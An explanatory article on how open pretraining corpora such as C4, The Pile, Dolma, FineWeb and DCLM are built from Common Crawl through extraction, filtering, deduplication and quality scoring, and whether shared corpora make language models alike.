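# Shared open pretraining datasets and the likeness of language models

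## What a pretraining corpus is, and what the claim of a common canon says

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using probabilities it learned from a very large collection of existing text, called its pretraining corpus. Many developers build their corpora from the same public archive of web pages, and some release the result for anyone to use. Models from different organizations can therefore learn from the same pages, or from pages that passed similar filters. Language models may thus share something like a canon, and some of the mistakes and opinions they have in common may come from it.

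### From corpus to assistant

The unit of text in this process is the token, usually a word or part of a word. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe the core of the method: given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program feeds the model passages from the corpus and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that fix its behavior) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a passage of T tokens, the quantity that training tries to lower is the average

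L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens).

In the passage "The cat sat on the mat", if the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2 based on the words before it, that token adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the sum. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.69. Training repeats such adjustments over billions or trillions of tokens, without anyone marking which sentences are true.

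L is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If nine in ten passages that began "The capital of Australia is" went on with "Sydney", the best-scoring model would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.9. Two models that fitted the same corpus perfectly would give the same probabilities for every passage in it, whatever their internal design. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a shared corpus to make models alike. But it is an idealization, because training typically makes only one pass or a few passes over the corpus, as Penedo and colleagues note, and most of what users type matches no passage in it, so each model has to generalize in its own way.

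This stage produces a base model, which can do many tasks if the user phrases them as text to continue. Penedo and colleagues give the example of a prompt that ends "translated to French is". But a base model does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind, since web pages contain both.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. Pretraining uses a massive, diverse corpus, while the post-training dataset is often orders of magnitude smaller and usually narrower in topic. Many developers now add midtraining between the two, using more specialized text such as code, mathematics and worked instructions.

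*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every phase of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from computer code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens, and a further 50 or 100 billion were used to train the model to handle long documents. Post-training then had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from prompts paired with good answers. In preference tuning, it learned from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks and received a reward for success, which a program could often check.

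The base model took about 47 of the 56 days spent training the larger size of Olmo 3, and Ettinger and colleagues put base-model development at over 90% of all computation. Time and computation are a poor guide to how much each stage influences the final model. From the same base model, the institute made one assistant that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, another that answers directly, and a third line of models that went straight to reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models from four developers with their post-trained versions and argues that post-training changes how a model reads out what it already represents. Developers also differ in the steps they take. OLMo 2 went through fine-tuning, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning, whereas Apertus 1.5, another model with public training data, had reinforcement learning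 before preference tuning and a separate alignment stage at the end.

The phases also overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in midtraining, so their "base" model had already been trained on some assistant-like text. Anyone who compares base models to isolate the effect of web text has to account for this.

### Common Crawl and four open corpora

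Common Crawl, an American non-profit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007, collected most of the web text in open corpora. It saves copies of web pages and publishes them about once a month as a new crawl, or snapshot, typically of more than two billion pages. The archive is free to download. It holds more than 10 petabytes and, by Common Crawl's count, over 300 billion pages.

Developers use Common Crawl largely because a web scraper at this scale takes significant resources and expertise to design and run, as Penedo and colleagues point out. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do run their own. The archive is not usable as it stands, however. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) reports that most of the text extracted from it was not natural language, and consisted largely of gibberish, menus, error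 messages and duplicates. So every developer who starts from Common Crawl has to make a corpus by choosing which text to keep.

Raffel and colleagues at Google made one of the first large corpora of this kind, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), to train their T5 model. They built it from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, and it came to about 750 gigabytes of English text.

EleutherAI, an open research group, released the Pile around the turn of 2021. The dataset combines 22 sources into 825 gibibytes of English text (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021). Filtered Common Crawl pages make up only about 18% of it by weight, and the rest comes from biomedical papers, books, court opinions, code and other sources.

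Dolma is a pretraining corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) report that it contains three trillion tokens from six kinds of source, and by their counts about 81% comes from Common Crawl.

FineWeb, which Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face released in 2024, contains 15 trillion tokens, all drawn from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl.

The stated size of a corpus depends on how it is measured. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, give C4 as 305 gigabytes, less than half of Google's figure, because they measured compressed files; they count 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, measured 839 gigabytes and 154 billion tokens for nearly the same text. Token counts are the better measure, but they too vary with how the software splits text into tokens.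 For The Pile, Soldaini and colleagues cite 387 billion tokens and Elazar and colleagues 286 billion. None of this affects the order of magnitude, and FineWeb is still roughly a hundred times the size of C4.

### Canon, curriculum, monoculture

A canon is a body of works that many people learn from, whether or not anyone decided they should, while a curriculum is a set of works or topics that an authority prescribes. Shared pretraining corpora are much more like a canon. No ministry or standards body requires developers to train on C4, yet Penedo and colleagues observed five years after its release that the training data for recent models still often included it.

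Developers can spread a canon by imitation, even when nobody copies the files. Soldaini and colleagues explicitly aimed to match the sources and methods of earlier corpora, as far as these were known, so that research on Dolma would carry over to other models. Ettinger and colleagues describe their pretraining mix as largely the same types of source that other open recipes use. A developer may thus end up with a corpus much like its rivals' for good reasons, such as comparability or proven results.

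Machine-learning researchers also use the word "curriculum" for the order in which one developer presents data to one model; Ettinger and colleagues use "data curriculum" in this sense. The comparison with a national curriculum is instead about content that many learners share, though in the case of models no authority prescribes it.

Monoculture is a term from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a single crop planted over a wide area. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as the state in which "many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm". They showed that it can cause harm even without the more obvious danger, a change in conditions that makes the shared algorithm fail for everyone at once.

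In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, they hold the same list, errors included, and the firm that goes second must take the second name on it. With an independent list of equal accuracy, the second firm would sometimes find that its own first choice was still free. Write π₁ and π₂ for the values of the first and second candidates on that independent list, and σ₁ for the first candidate on the rival's. The expected gain from independence is then

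E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1{π₁ ≠ σ₁}],

where the last factor equals 1 when the two lists disagree at the top and 0 otherwise. Under fairly mild conditions this gain is positive. Kleinberg and Raghavan then prove that for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm which each firm would rationally adopt whatever its rival did, although the two would together have hired better people if both had kept their own evaluators.

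How much this matters in practice is debatable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare, but it leaves other models of monoculture to future work. The logic of the second list still carries over to language models. A person who checks one model's answer against another's gains only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

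Kleinberg and Raghavan's definition of monoculture requires systems to use the same algorithm, which is too strict for models that merely learned from the same text. Two later papers loosened it. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) observed that almost all leading language systems of the time were adapted from a few pretrained models, such as BERT and T5, and warned that the systems might all inherit the same biases from these shared models. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widened "monoculture" to cover similar systems that share components, including training data. A common corpus can count as a monoculture only under this wider definition. They also proposed that sharing components makes systems fail the same people more often (the component-sharing hypothesis).

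### Three links

The claim of a common canon consists of three claims. The first is that much of the text language models learn from comes from a few corpora, or from corpora made with similar recipes. The second is that models resemble each other in their mistakes and opinions more than independent models would. The third is that the texts they share cause this resemblance.

The claims about inputs, outputs and cause each need different evidence. Documentation of training data can settle the claim about inputs, at least for developers who publish it. To test the claim about outputs, researchers have to put the same questions to many models and compare the answers. The claim about cause is the hardest to test because it requires a comparison in which only the corpus changes. Such experiments are feasible on a small scale. To choose among filters for FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained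 over 70 small models. Within each comparison, the models had the same design, size and amount of training but different data. The researchers trained two models on each version of the data, with different random starting points and different samples of the text, to avoid mistaking chance differences for effects of the filter. They were comparing test scores, but the same design could show whether models grow more alike when they share a corpus.

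This step is necessary because the other two claims don't establish the cause. Suppose that five companies all pretrain on FineWeb, and all five of their assistants answer yes when asked whether a town should close its main street to cars. A researcher finds no such leaning in the five base models, which continue the question with arguments against closure about as often as with arguments for it. The researcher then learns that all five companies bought their post-training examples from one contractor, whose writers favored pedestrian streets. The inputs are concentrated and the outputs are alike, but the corpus did not produce the agreement. If the companies had pretrained on five unrelated corpora and kept the contractor, we would expect the same five answers.

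The contractor is fictional, but language models do share ingredients from outside the web corpus. The midtraining data for Olmo 3 include reasoning traces from QwQ, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, so some of what Olmo 3 has in common with Alibaba's models may have come directly from one of them. Agreement can also arise without any shared component. Bommasani and colleagues point out that managers at different companies often picked the same applicants long before hiring involved algorithms, either because the companies had the same needs or because the managers had the same prejudices. Language models, too, may agree because a question has one right answer, or one especially plausible wrong answer.

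## How a web crawl becomes a training corpus

Developers who start from Common Crawl discard most of it. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes removing nearly 90% of the archive's documents to make RefinedWeb, a corpus of five trillion tokens. How much two corpora overlap therefore depends on whether their makers discarded the same pages.

Most dataset makers take the same broad steps. They extract the text from each page, keep pages in the language they want, apply hand-written rules and remove duplicates. Some also use a small model to score pages for quality. The order of the steps varies a little between datasets, and the thresholds vary more.

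An invented page can show what the steps do. A smallholder has a guide to raising chicks on her website. The page has a menu of six links, a headline, eight paragraphs totalling about 400 words, an unpunctuated list of ten pieces of equipment, and a counter that reads "3 likes". In one paragraph she writes that she can sex most chicks at about six weeks.

### Text extraction and language identification

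Common Crawl publishes each page both as raw HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page, and as text that a simple program extracted from that code. Raffel and colleagues built C4 from the text files, which save developers a lot of work but leave menus and advertisements mixed in with the sentences. RefinedWeb and FineWeb therefore use text extracted from the HTML by trafilatura, an open-source program that tries to keep only the main content of a page. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained small models on about 28 billion tokens of each kind of text, with almost no other filtering, and the models trained on trafilatura's text scored clearly higher.

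Extraction leaves traces in the finished corpus. DCLM-Baseline, another popular open corpus, was extracted with a program called resiliparse. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, note that resiliparse very often inserts a blank line between sentences, which makes text from this corpus easy to recognize. The text-only file of the smallholder's guide would still contain her six menu links, while trafilatura would probably drop them and the counter.

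Some dataset makers also discard pages based on their web address before extracting any text. RefinedWeb's makers used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and scored addresses for suspicious words, in order to filter out fraudulent and adult sites. They also left out Wikipedia, arXiv and other well-regarded sources because they expected developers to add those separately. A model trained on a web corpus that excludes Wikipedia may therefore still have learned from Wikipedia.

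The next step is to identify the language. Raffel and colleagues kept a page only if the program langdetect gave it a probability of at least 0.99 of being English. In the April 2019 snapshot, Dodge and colleagues counted 1.1 billion English pages with 1.4 trillion tokens before any other cleaning. The RefinedWeb team instead used a fastText classifier from CCNet, an earlier pipeline for Common Crawl. The classifier recognizes 176 languages from short sequences of letters. The team removed any page whose best-scoring language fell below 0.65, then kept the English pages. After this step, 48% of the original documents were left, and language accounted for most of the loss.

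FineWeb used a fastText classifier with a threshold of 0.65, and Dolma also used fastText. Scores from fastText and C4's program are not strictly comparable, but C4's threshold of 0.99 is demanding. A page in English with a few lines of Yoruba could well fail C4's test and pass FineWeb's. The smallholder's guide is entirely in plain English, so it should pass both.

### Rules written by hand

After these steps the corpus still contains much text that nobody would want a model to imitate, such as lists of search keywords and fragments of code. Raffel and colleagues removed it with a few simple rules. Two years later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a second set in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a paper about its model Gopher. DeepMind had written these rules for MassiveWeb, the web portion of Gopher's training data. Most of the rules in later corpora come from one of these two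 sets.

| What the rules check | C4 (2019) | Gopher (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Remove pages with fewer than 5 sentences and lines with fewer than 3 words | Remove pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words |
| Line endings | Keep only lines that end in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | Remove pages where more than 30% of lines end in an ellipsis |
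| Code and clutter | Remove pages with a curly bracket, and lines with the word "Javascript" | Remove pages with more than one hash sign, or more than one ellipsis, per ten words; remove pages where more than 90% of lines start with a bullet |
| Natural English | Remove pages with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" | Require a mean word length of 3 to 10 characters, a letter in at least 80% of words, and at least two of the words *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* |
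| Offensive content | Remove pages with any word on a blocklist | Remove pages that fail Google's SafeSearch filter |

DeepMind's team added 13 limits on repetition within a page. For example, they removed a page if more than 30% of its lines were duplicates, or if its most frequent two-word phrase made up more than 20% of its characters. Search-engine spam often fails these tests. The team also added the limits because language models tend to repeat themselves, which may be partly due to repetitive text in their training data.

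Staff at Shutterstock, a stock image company, originally wrote C4's blocklist to keep certain words out of the suggestions that appear as a user types in the company's search box. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) acknowledges that the choice of words is subjective and gives the question the staff asked themselves: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" This is a sensible question for a search box, where a wrong decision means a user misses one suggestion. But C4 removes an entire page if it contains a single listed word, whatever the rest of the page is about. The list includes "sex", so C4 excludes the smallholder's guide.

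Dodge and colleagues measured the blocklist's effect by rebuilding C4 without it. Their version has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in C4. The blocklist therefore removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. Removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens and surviving pages about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The blocklist also disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. After all the rules and deduplication, C4 retains 11% of the English tokens in its snapshot.

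The DeepMind team cited these findings as a reason to use SafeSearch instead of a word list. They also decided against using any classifier trained on examples of good text, arguing that it could erase dialects or favor one demographic group. To check their simpler rules, they trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on five gigabytes of text from each stage of the process. The rules greatly improved the models' predictions on three test collections, and deduplication improved them further.

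Later corpora combined the two sets of rules. RefinedWeb adopted Gopher's rules for quality and repetition and added a filter for stray lines such as "3 likes". If the filter would delete more than 5% of a page, RefinedWeb dropped the whole page. Its rules removed about half of the remaining documents, which left 23% of the original archive. Dolma took rules from both Gopher and C4 and added filters for toxic text.

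For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues applied Gopher's rules with the original thresholds. These rules and the address and language filters left about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. After deduplication, models trained on the much older C4 still did better on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. Penedo and colleagues then tried C4's rules one at a time on the snapshot Google had used to make C4. The rule on line endings helped most, but it alone deleted around 30% of all tokens. The curly-bracket rule deleted 2.8%, the rule on length 4.3%, and the rest less than 0.5% each.

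FineWeb kept the rules that removed little text and looked for a substitute for the one that removed a lot. It compared more than 50 statistics across two versions of an old crawl snapshot, one better and one worse, to find values that were more common in the worse one. This gave 16 candidate rules. FineWeb tested these by training models and kept three. It excludes a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. Together these rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. The final dataset has 15 trillion tokens.

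The C4 rules that FineWeb's makers tested and adopted do not include the blocklist, so the two recipes treat the smallholder's guide differently. Without the menu and the counter, her page has 19 lines. The eight paragraphs, 42% of the lines, end in punctuation. The other 58%, the headline and the ten items of equipment, are short, but they are still under the limit for short lines. FineWeb therefore keeps the page, including the equipment list, which C4's rule on line endings would have deleted even if the page had passed the blocklist.

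If she had listed fifteen items instead of ten, two-thirds of her lines would have been short, and the page would have barely passed. With sixteen, it would have failed. Such cutoffs make sense on average over billions of pages but are fairly arbitrary for any single page, and two corpora that use the same cutoff also share its arbitrary effects.

### Deduplication

Much of the text on the web is duplicated. Elazar and colleagues found that about 50% of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model, were exact duplicates of others. The figure for The Pile was over 60%, though its makers had repeated some sources deliberately. Duplicates make a model more likely to memorize passages, and they give some texts far more weight than others for no good reason.

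The simplest way to find duplicate text is to look for exact matches. Raffel and colleagues kept only one copy of any run of three sentences that occurred more than once in C4. But exact matching misses copies with a few altered words, so most later corpora use MinHash, a method for finding near-duplicates.

In FineWeb's version, a program lists every run of five consecutive words on a page. The similarity *s* of two pages is the number of runs that both contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. Nobody can compare every pair among billions of pages, so the program applies a hash function, which turns each run of words into a number that is effectively random, and notes the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability *s*. The program repeats this with 112 hash functions, arranged in 14 buckets of 8, and treats two pages as duplicates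 if all eight numbers match in at least one bucket. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The program has about a 5% chance of directly catching a pair of pages with a similarity of 0.5, a 77% chance at 0.75, and a chance of over 99.9% at 0.9. If a feed merchant copies the smallholder's guide onto his own site with a new opening paragraph, and the similarity is 0.8, the chance is 92%. When the program catches the pair, it keeps one of the two pages at random, so the surviving copy may well be the merchant's.

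RefinedWeb's makers deduplicated more aggressively than most. They used 9,000 hashes per page, compared with 10 for The Pile, and also deleted any exact run of more than 50 tokens that appeared elsewhere. This halved the data again, to about 12% of its original size. When they deduplicated C4, The Pile and two versions of OSCAR, another open web corpus, scores rose by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points each time. Their hand-written rules were less reliable and lowered the score on the newer version of OSCAR.

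More deduplication does not always produce better training data, though Penedo and colleagues assumed it would when they began work on FineWeb. They first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest, which cut the data to 4 trillion tokens and removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots. Models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on data with all the duplicates left in. To find out why, the researchers trained one model on the text that survived from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text that was removed from it. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving text included more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, presumably because good pages tend to stay online and so turn up again in later snapshots.

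FineWeb's makers then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's scores. The same page can therefore appear in FineWeb up to 96 times, once for each snapshot. If Common Crawl visited the smallholder's guide for twelve of the snapshots, FineWeb could hold twelve copies. RefinedWeb would hold one, because its makers also removed addresses that recurred across snapshots. The guide would then have more weight in FineWeb, which matters almost as much as inclusion for the idea of a canon, since a model learns more from text that appears more often in its training data.

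### Three ways to score quality

Rules of this kind can reject gibberish, but they can't distinguish a good explanation from a dull one, so some dataset makers score text for quality. The main scores use Wikipedia, helpful answers, or school lessons as the standard for good text.

CCNet's makers used Wikipedia. They trained a simple language model on it, one that predicts each word from the few words before it, and then computed the perplexity of every crawled page under that model. For a page of T tokens,

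perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | earlier tokens)).

The exponent is the same average that training is meant to lower, so perplexity is that average on a different scale. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model has at each step. If the model gives every word of a page a probability of 1/200, the perplexity is 200. "The hen is the female of the domestic fowl" would have a low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, and "lol my girls went broody again" a high one.

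The CCNet pipeline sorts pages by perplexity into a head, a middle and a tail, with the most Wikipedia-like pages in the head. Dolma's web pages went through this sorting. So did those of RedPajama-V2, a much larger successor to RedPajama, and that dataset kept the head and the middle. Mansour and Heckel regard this as light filtering compared with what came later.

*Scaling Language Models* points out that perplexity is a flawed measure of quality because a page that repeats itself is easy to predict, so it can score well however bad it is. The DeepMind team decided against using perplexity, partly for this reason and partly because of the cost and the risk of bias.

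A classifier at least partly avoids the problem of repetition because it learns directly to separate good examples from ordinary pages. OpenAI used one for GPT-3, with Wikipedia, books and a collection called WebText as the good examples. WebText consists of pages that users of the discussion site Reddit linked to in posts with a score of at least three. The Pile's makers also filtered their crawled pages by likeness to WebText. Reddit users' votes therefore influenced the selection of pages that no Reddit user may ever have seen.

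DCLM-Baseline also uses Reddit, but to help train a classifier that distinguishes good examples from ordinary pages in RefinedWeb. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from high-scoring posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Pages that resemble a helpful answer therefore get a high score. This makes pretraining even harder to separate from post-training, because even if the corpus contained no instruction data, a base model trained on it would have learned from pages chosen for their likeness to an assistant's replies.

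FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected using a language model's ratings. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion in the prompt that a page met. To avoid favoring highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts, they told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge.

Running such a large model on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict Llama's ratings from a numerical summary of each page. They trained it on 410,000 of the rated pages and checked it on the other 50,000. Running the classifier on all of FineWeb still took 6,000 hours of computation on high-end chips. They then kept the pages with a predicted rating of 3 or more, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

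The selection raised a test model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. It also shifted the corpus toward education, history and culture, and away from business, entertainment and travel.

Penedo and colleagues report that the classifier has an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3. F1 combines the share of selected pages that deserved selection with the share of deserving pages that the classifier found. A page counted as deserving if Llama 3 had given it a 3 or higher, so the score measures how well the classifier agrees with Llama 3, not whether a teacher would have agreed.

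If Llama 3 has a bias about what counts as educational, the classifier learns it, and every model trained on FineWeb-Edu learns from text selected with that bias. According to Penedo and colleagues, Meta also used the technique for Llama 3's own training data, and Microsoft used it for its Phi-3 models, though neither company has released those data.

The three scores could disagree about the smallholder's guide. Her chatty style might put it in the middle group by perplexity, so RedPajama-V2 would keep it. It explains a practical task in simple steps, which should help it with the DCLM classifier. Llama might give it a 2, as useful to a hobbyist but not much like a school lesson, and FineWeb-Edu would then exclude it. These outcomes are guesses, but they illustrate that there is much more room for disagreement at this step than at the earlier ones. Developers who applied the same rules but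 chose different scores could still end up with corpora that have little text in common.

A language model can also rewrite pages instead of rating them. This could erase the differences between corpora, since every page would then be in the same model's style. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to tell passages of C4 from passages of FineWeb, and it was 87% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. They then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the passages and repeated the test.

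Accuracy fell only to 83% when the model rewrote sentence by sentence and to 80% when it had more freedom, but it fell to 66% when the prompt also discouraged line breaks, lists and other formatting. So rewriting removes some of the features that identify a recipe, mainly those of layout, and the remaining ones presumably come from the choice of pages. Rewriting could still make two corpora more alike in style if both makers used the same model.

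### Why the recipes recur

Part of the explanation is that the recipes are easy to copy. Google released C4 with its code, the Allen Institute for AI released the tools behind Dolma, and Hugging Face released datatrove, the software behind FineWeb. RedPajama-V2 goes further. Its pages come with labels already computed using the rules of CCNet, C4, Gopher and RefinedWeb, so a developer can apply one of those recipes by selecting pages by their labels, without running any filter.

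Testing a new recipe is expensive. The FineWeb team used about 80,000 hours of chip time on its test models. Most groups can't afford this, so a threshold that worked for somebody else is a reasonable place to start.

Gopher's rules have been reused especially widely. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) extends the RefinedWeb pipeline to ten more languages, with a new list of common words for each, but keeps the requirement that a page contain at least two of them. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual successor to FineWeb, does much the same for its languages and chooses the common words by frequency. *Latxa* (2024) builds a Basque corpus using Dolma's default thresholds, but adjusts those for page and word length. It also checks for "lorem ipsum" and curly brackets, as Google's team did for English in 2019.

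*FLUX* (2026) presents a new pipeline with the most recent and most literal copy of Gopher's quality filter. The copy has the same seven criteria, including the minimum of 50 words and the requirement of two common words, and every threshold is unchanged after five years. The pipeline then adds other limits, for example on the shares of digits, web addresses and parentheses in a page.

Not every corpus copies Gopher's rules exactly. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai corpus, found that Gopher's length limits removed very few documents. Raising the minimum from 50 words to 171 lowered the average perplexity of the remaining pages. This is weak evidence of better quality, given the problem with perplexity, but *Mangosteen* at least tested the number before using it. It also had to replace the rule about alphabetic characters with one about Thai letters. In general, the structure of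 Gopher's rules seems to transfer to other languages better than the exact values do.

Copying matters more because most developers choose among recipes by similar standards, comparing small test models by their scores on public benchmarks. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. In earlier small-scale tests of RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues averaged scores on six. The two sets share four benchmarks: HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA (physical common sense) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The DCLM-Baseline team also chose each of its steps by training and scoring test models. Such tests can lead one corpus to resemble another. The FineWeb team went back to C4's rules specifically because C4 did better on HellaSwag.

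Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, give a more precise account of what a benchmark selects for. They compared how often each word occurs in a corpus with how often it occurs in a benchmark. If P(w) is the frequency of a word in the corpus and Q(w) its frequency in the benchmark, their measure is

−Σ Q(w) log P(w),

summed over the words of the benchmark. The value is low when the corpus often uses the words that the benchmark often uses. The measure ignores word order and meaning entirely.

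Even so, it predicted the results well. Kim and colleagues trained models with 3.4 billion parameters on equal amounts of C4, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. On all eight benchmarks they compared at this size, the corpus with the closest word frequencies produced the best score, and the other two ranked in the predicted order. FineWeb-Edu came first on school science questions, and C4, despite its age, came first on HellaSwag and PIQA.

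These corpora differ in more than word frequencies, so this result is only a correlation. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment within DCLM-Baseline. They ranked its documents by how much each one brought the corpus closer to the vocabulary of seven benchmarks, kept between 20% and 100% of them, and trained each model on the same number of tokens. The fewer documents they kept, the better the models did on those seven benchmarks. Scores rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit improvement in the measure. There was no such trend on four other benchmarks.

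Developers who choose filters by benchmark scores are thus partly selecting for the benchmarks' vocabulary. If they all use the same benchmarks, their corpora should shift in the same direction. The effect is probably much weaker than in this experiment, because Kim and colleagues selected documents for exactly this property, while a developer usually picks from a few candidate filters.

Developers who use the same benchmarks can still build different corpora. FineWeb-Edu's makers chose a minimum rating of 3 as a compromise between performance on knowledge tests and on tests like HellaSwag. A developer who cared about only one kind of test could have chosen a different minimum. DCLM-Baseline's makers also relied on benchmark scores, but they chose a classifier trained on quite different examples of good text.

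Shared benchmarks may have a stronger effect through what they don't measure. DeepMind's team had avoided quality classifiers because they feared erasing dialects. FineWeb-Edu's makers adopted one after benchmark scores went up. But none of the eight benchmarks they had used to build FineWeb measures how well a model handles a dialect, so a filter could remove every page in some variety of English without lowering any of those scores.

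## Which models learned from which corpora

Open models of the early 2020s usually learned from a single corpus, often one made by their own developer. Google trained T5 on C4, and EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo and then Pythia on The Pile. Other researchers reused The Pile partly because it let them compare new model designs on identical text. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, the 2025 announcement of a successor corpus, cites RWKV and Mamba as examples of such designs.

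Since about 2024, developers have tended to combine several corpora, many of them from other organizations. The table lists models with documented training data and the main corpora their web text came from.

| Model | Developer | Year | Main corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Google | 2019 | C4 |
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 2021 | The Pile |
| LLaMA | Meta | 2023 | Meta's own mix, which RedPajama imitates |
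| Pythia | EleutherAI | 2023 | The Pile |
| Falcon, Falcon 2 | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 2023, 2024 | RefinedWeb |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 | Dolma |
| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 | DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb, Dolma, Dolmino |
| EuroLLM | European consortium | 2024 | FineWeb-Edu, RedPajama-V2, HPLT, MADLAD-400, CulturaX, mC4 |
| Marin 8B | Stanford-led project | 2025 | DCLM-Baseline, Nemotron-CC, Dolma, Dolmino |
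| Comma v0.1 | EleutherAI and partners | 2025 | Common Pile |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 2025 | FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb2, FineWeb2-HQ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 2025 | FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-HQ, FineWeb2, FineWeb2-HQ, DCLM-Edu |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 2025 | Dolma 3, a new selection from Common Crawl |

The entries for OLMo 2, EuroLLM, Marin and Apertus come from a table of seven models' pretraining datasets in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025). The entry for SmolLM3 follows Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025).

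Many prominent models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, are missing from the table because their developers released the parameters but not the corpus. The chip company NVIDIA develops its own Nemotron models and also supplies text to other developers. Marin's developers used Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's filtered version of Common Crawl.

### How much the recent models share

Most of the corpora in the lower half of the table belong to one of three families: FineWeb, started by Hugging Face; DCLM, which began as a research collaboration on training data; and Dolma, from the Allen Institute. Ceron and colleagues report that Olmo 3 shares seven datasets with SmolLM3, seven with Marin, and two large ones with Apertus.

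These counts are approximate, and they come from a table whose relevant column is for OLMo 2, not Olmo 3. The seven datasets that OLMo 2 shares with SmolLM3 appear to be DCLM-Baseline, Dolmino, Wikipedia, arXiv, peS2o (scientific papers), FLAN (instruction tasks), and some version of FineWeb. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute replaced peS2o with academic PDFs from its own crawl, and DCLM-Baseline with a new selection of web pages.

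However, Ceron and colleagues left out datasets of code and mathematics, and the two models share some of those. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 both learned from two Hugging Face datasets: Stack-Edu, a set of educational code, and FineMath, a set of web pages about mathematics.

Counting shared dataset names also gives every dataset the same weight, even though in Olmo 3's pretraining, Common Crawl contributed about 1,800 times as many tokens as Wikipedia and Wikibooks together. Dolmino contains parts of DCLM, so counting both includes some pages twice.

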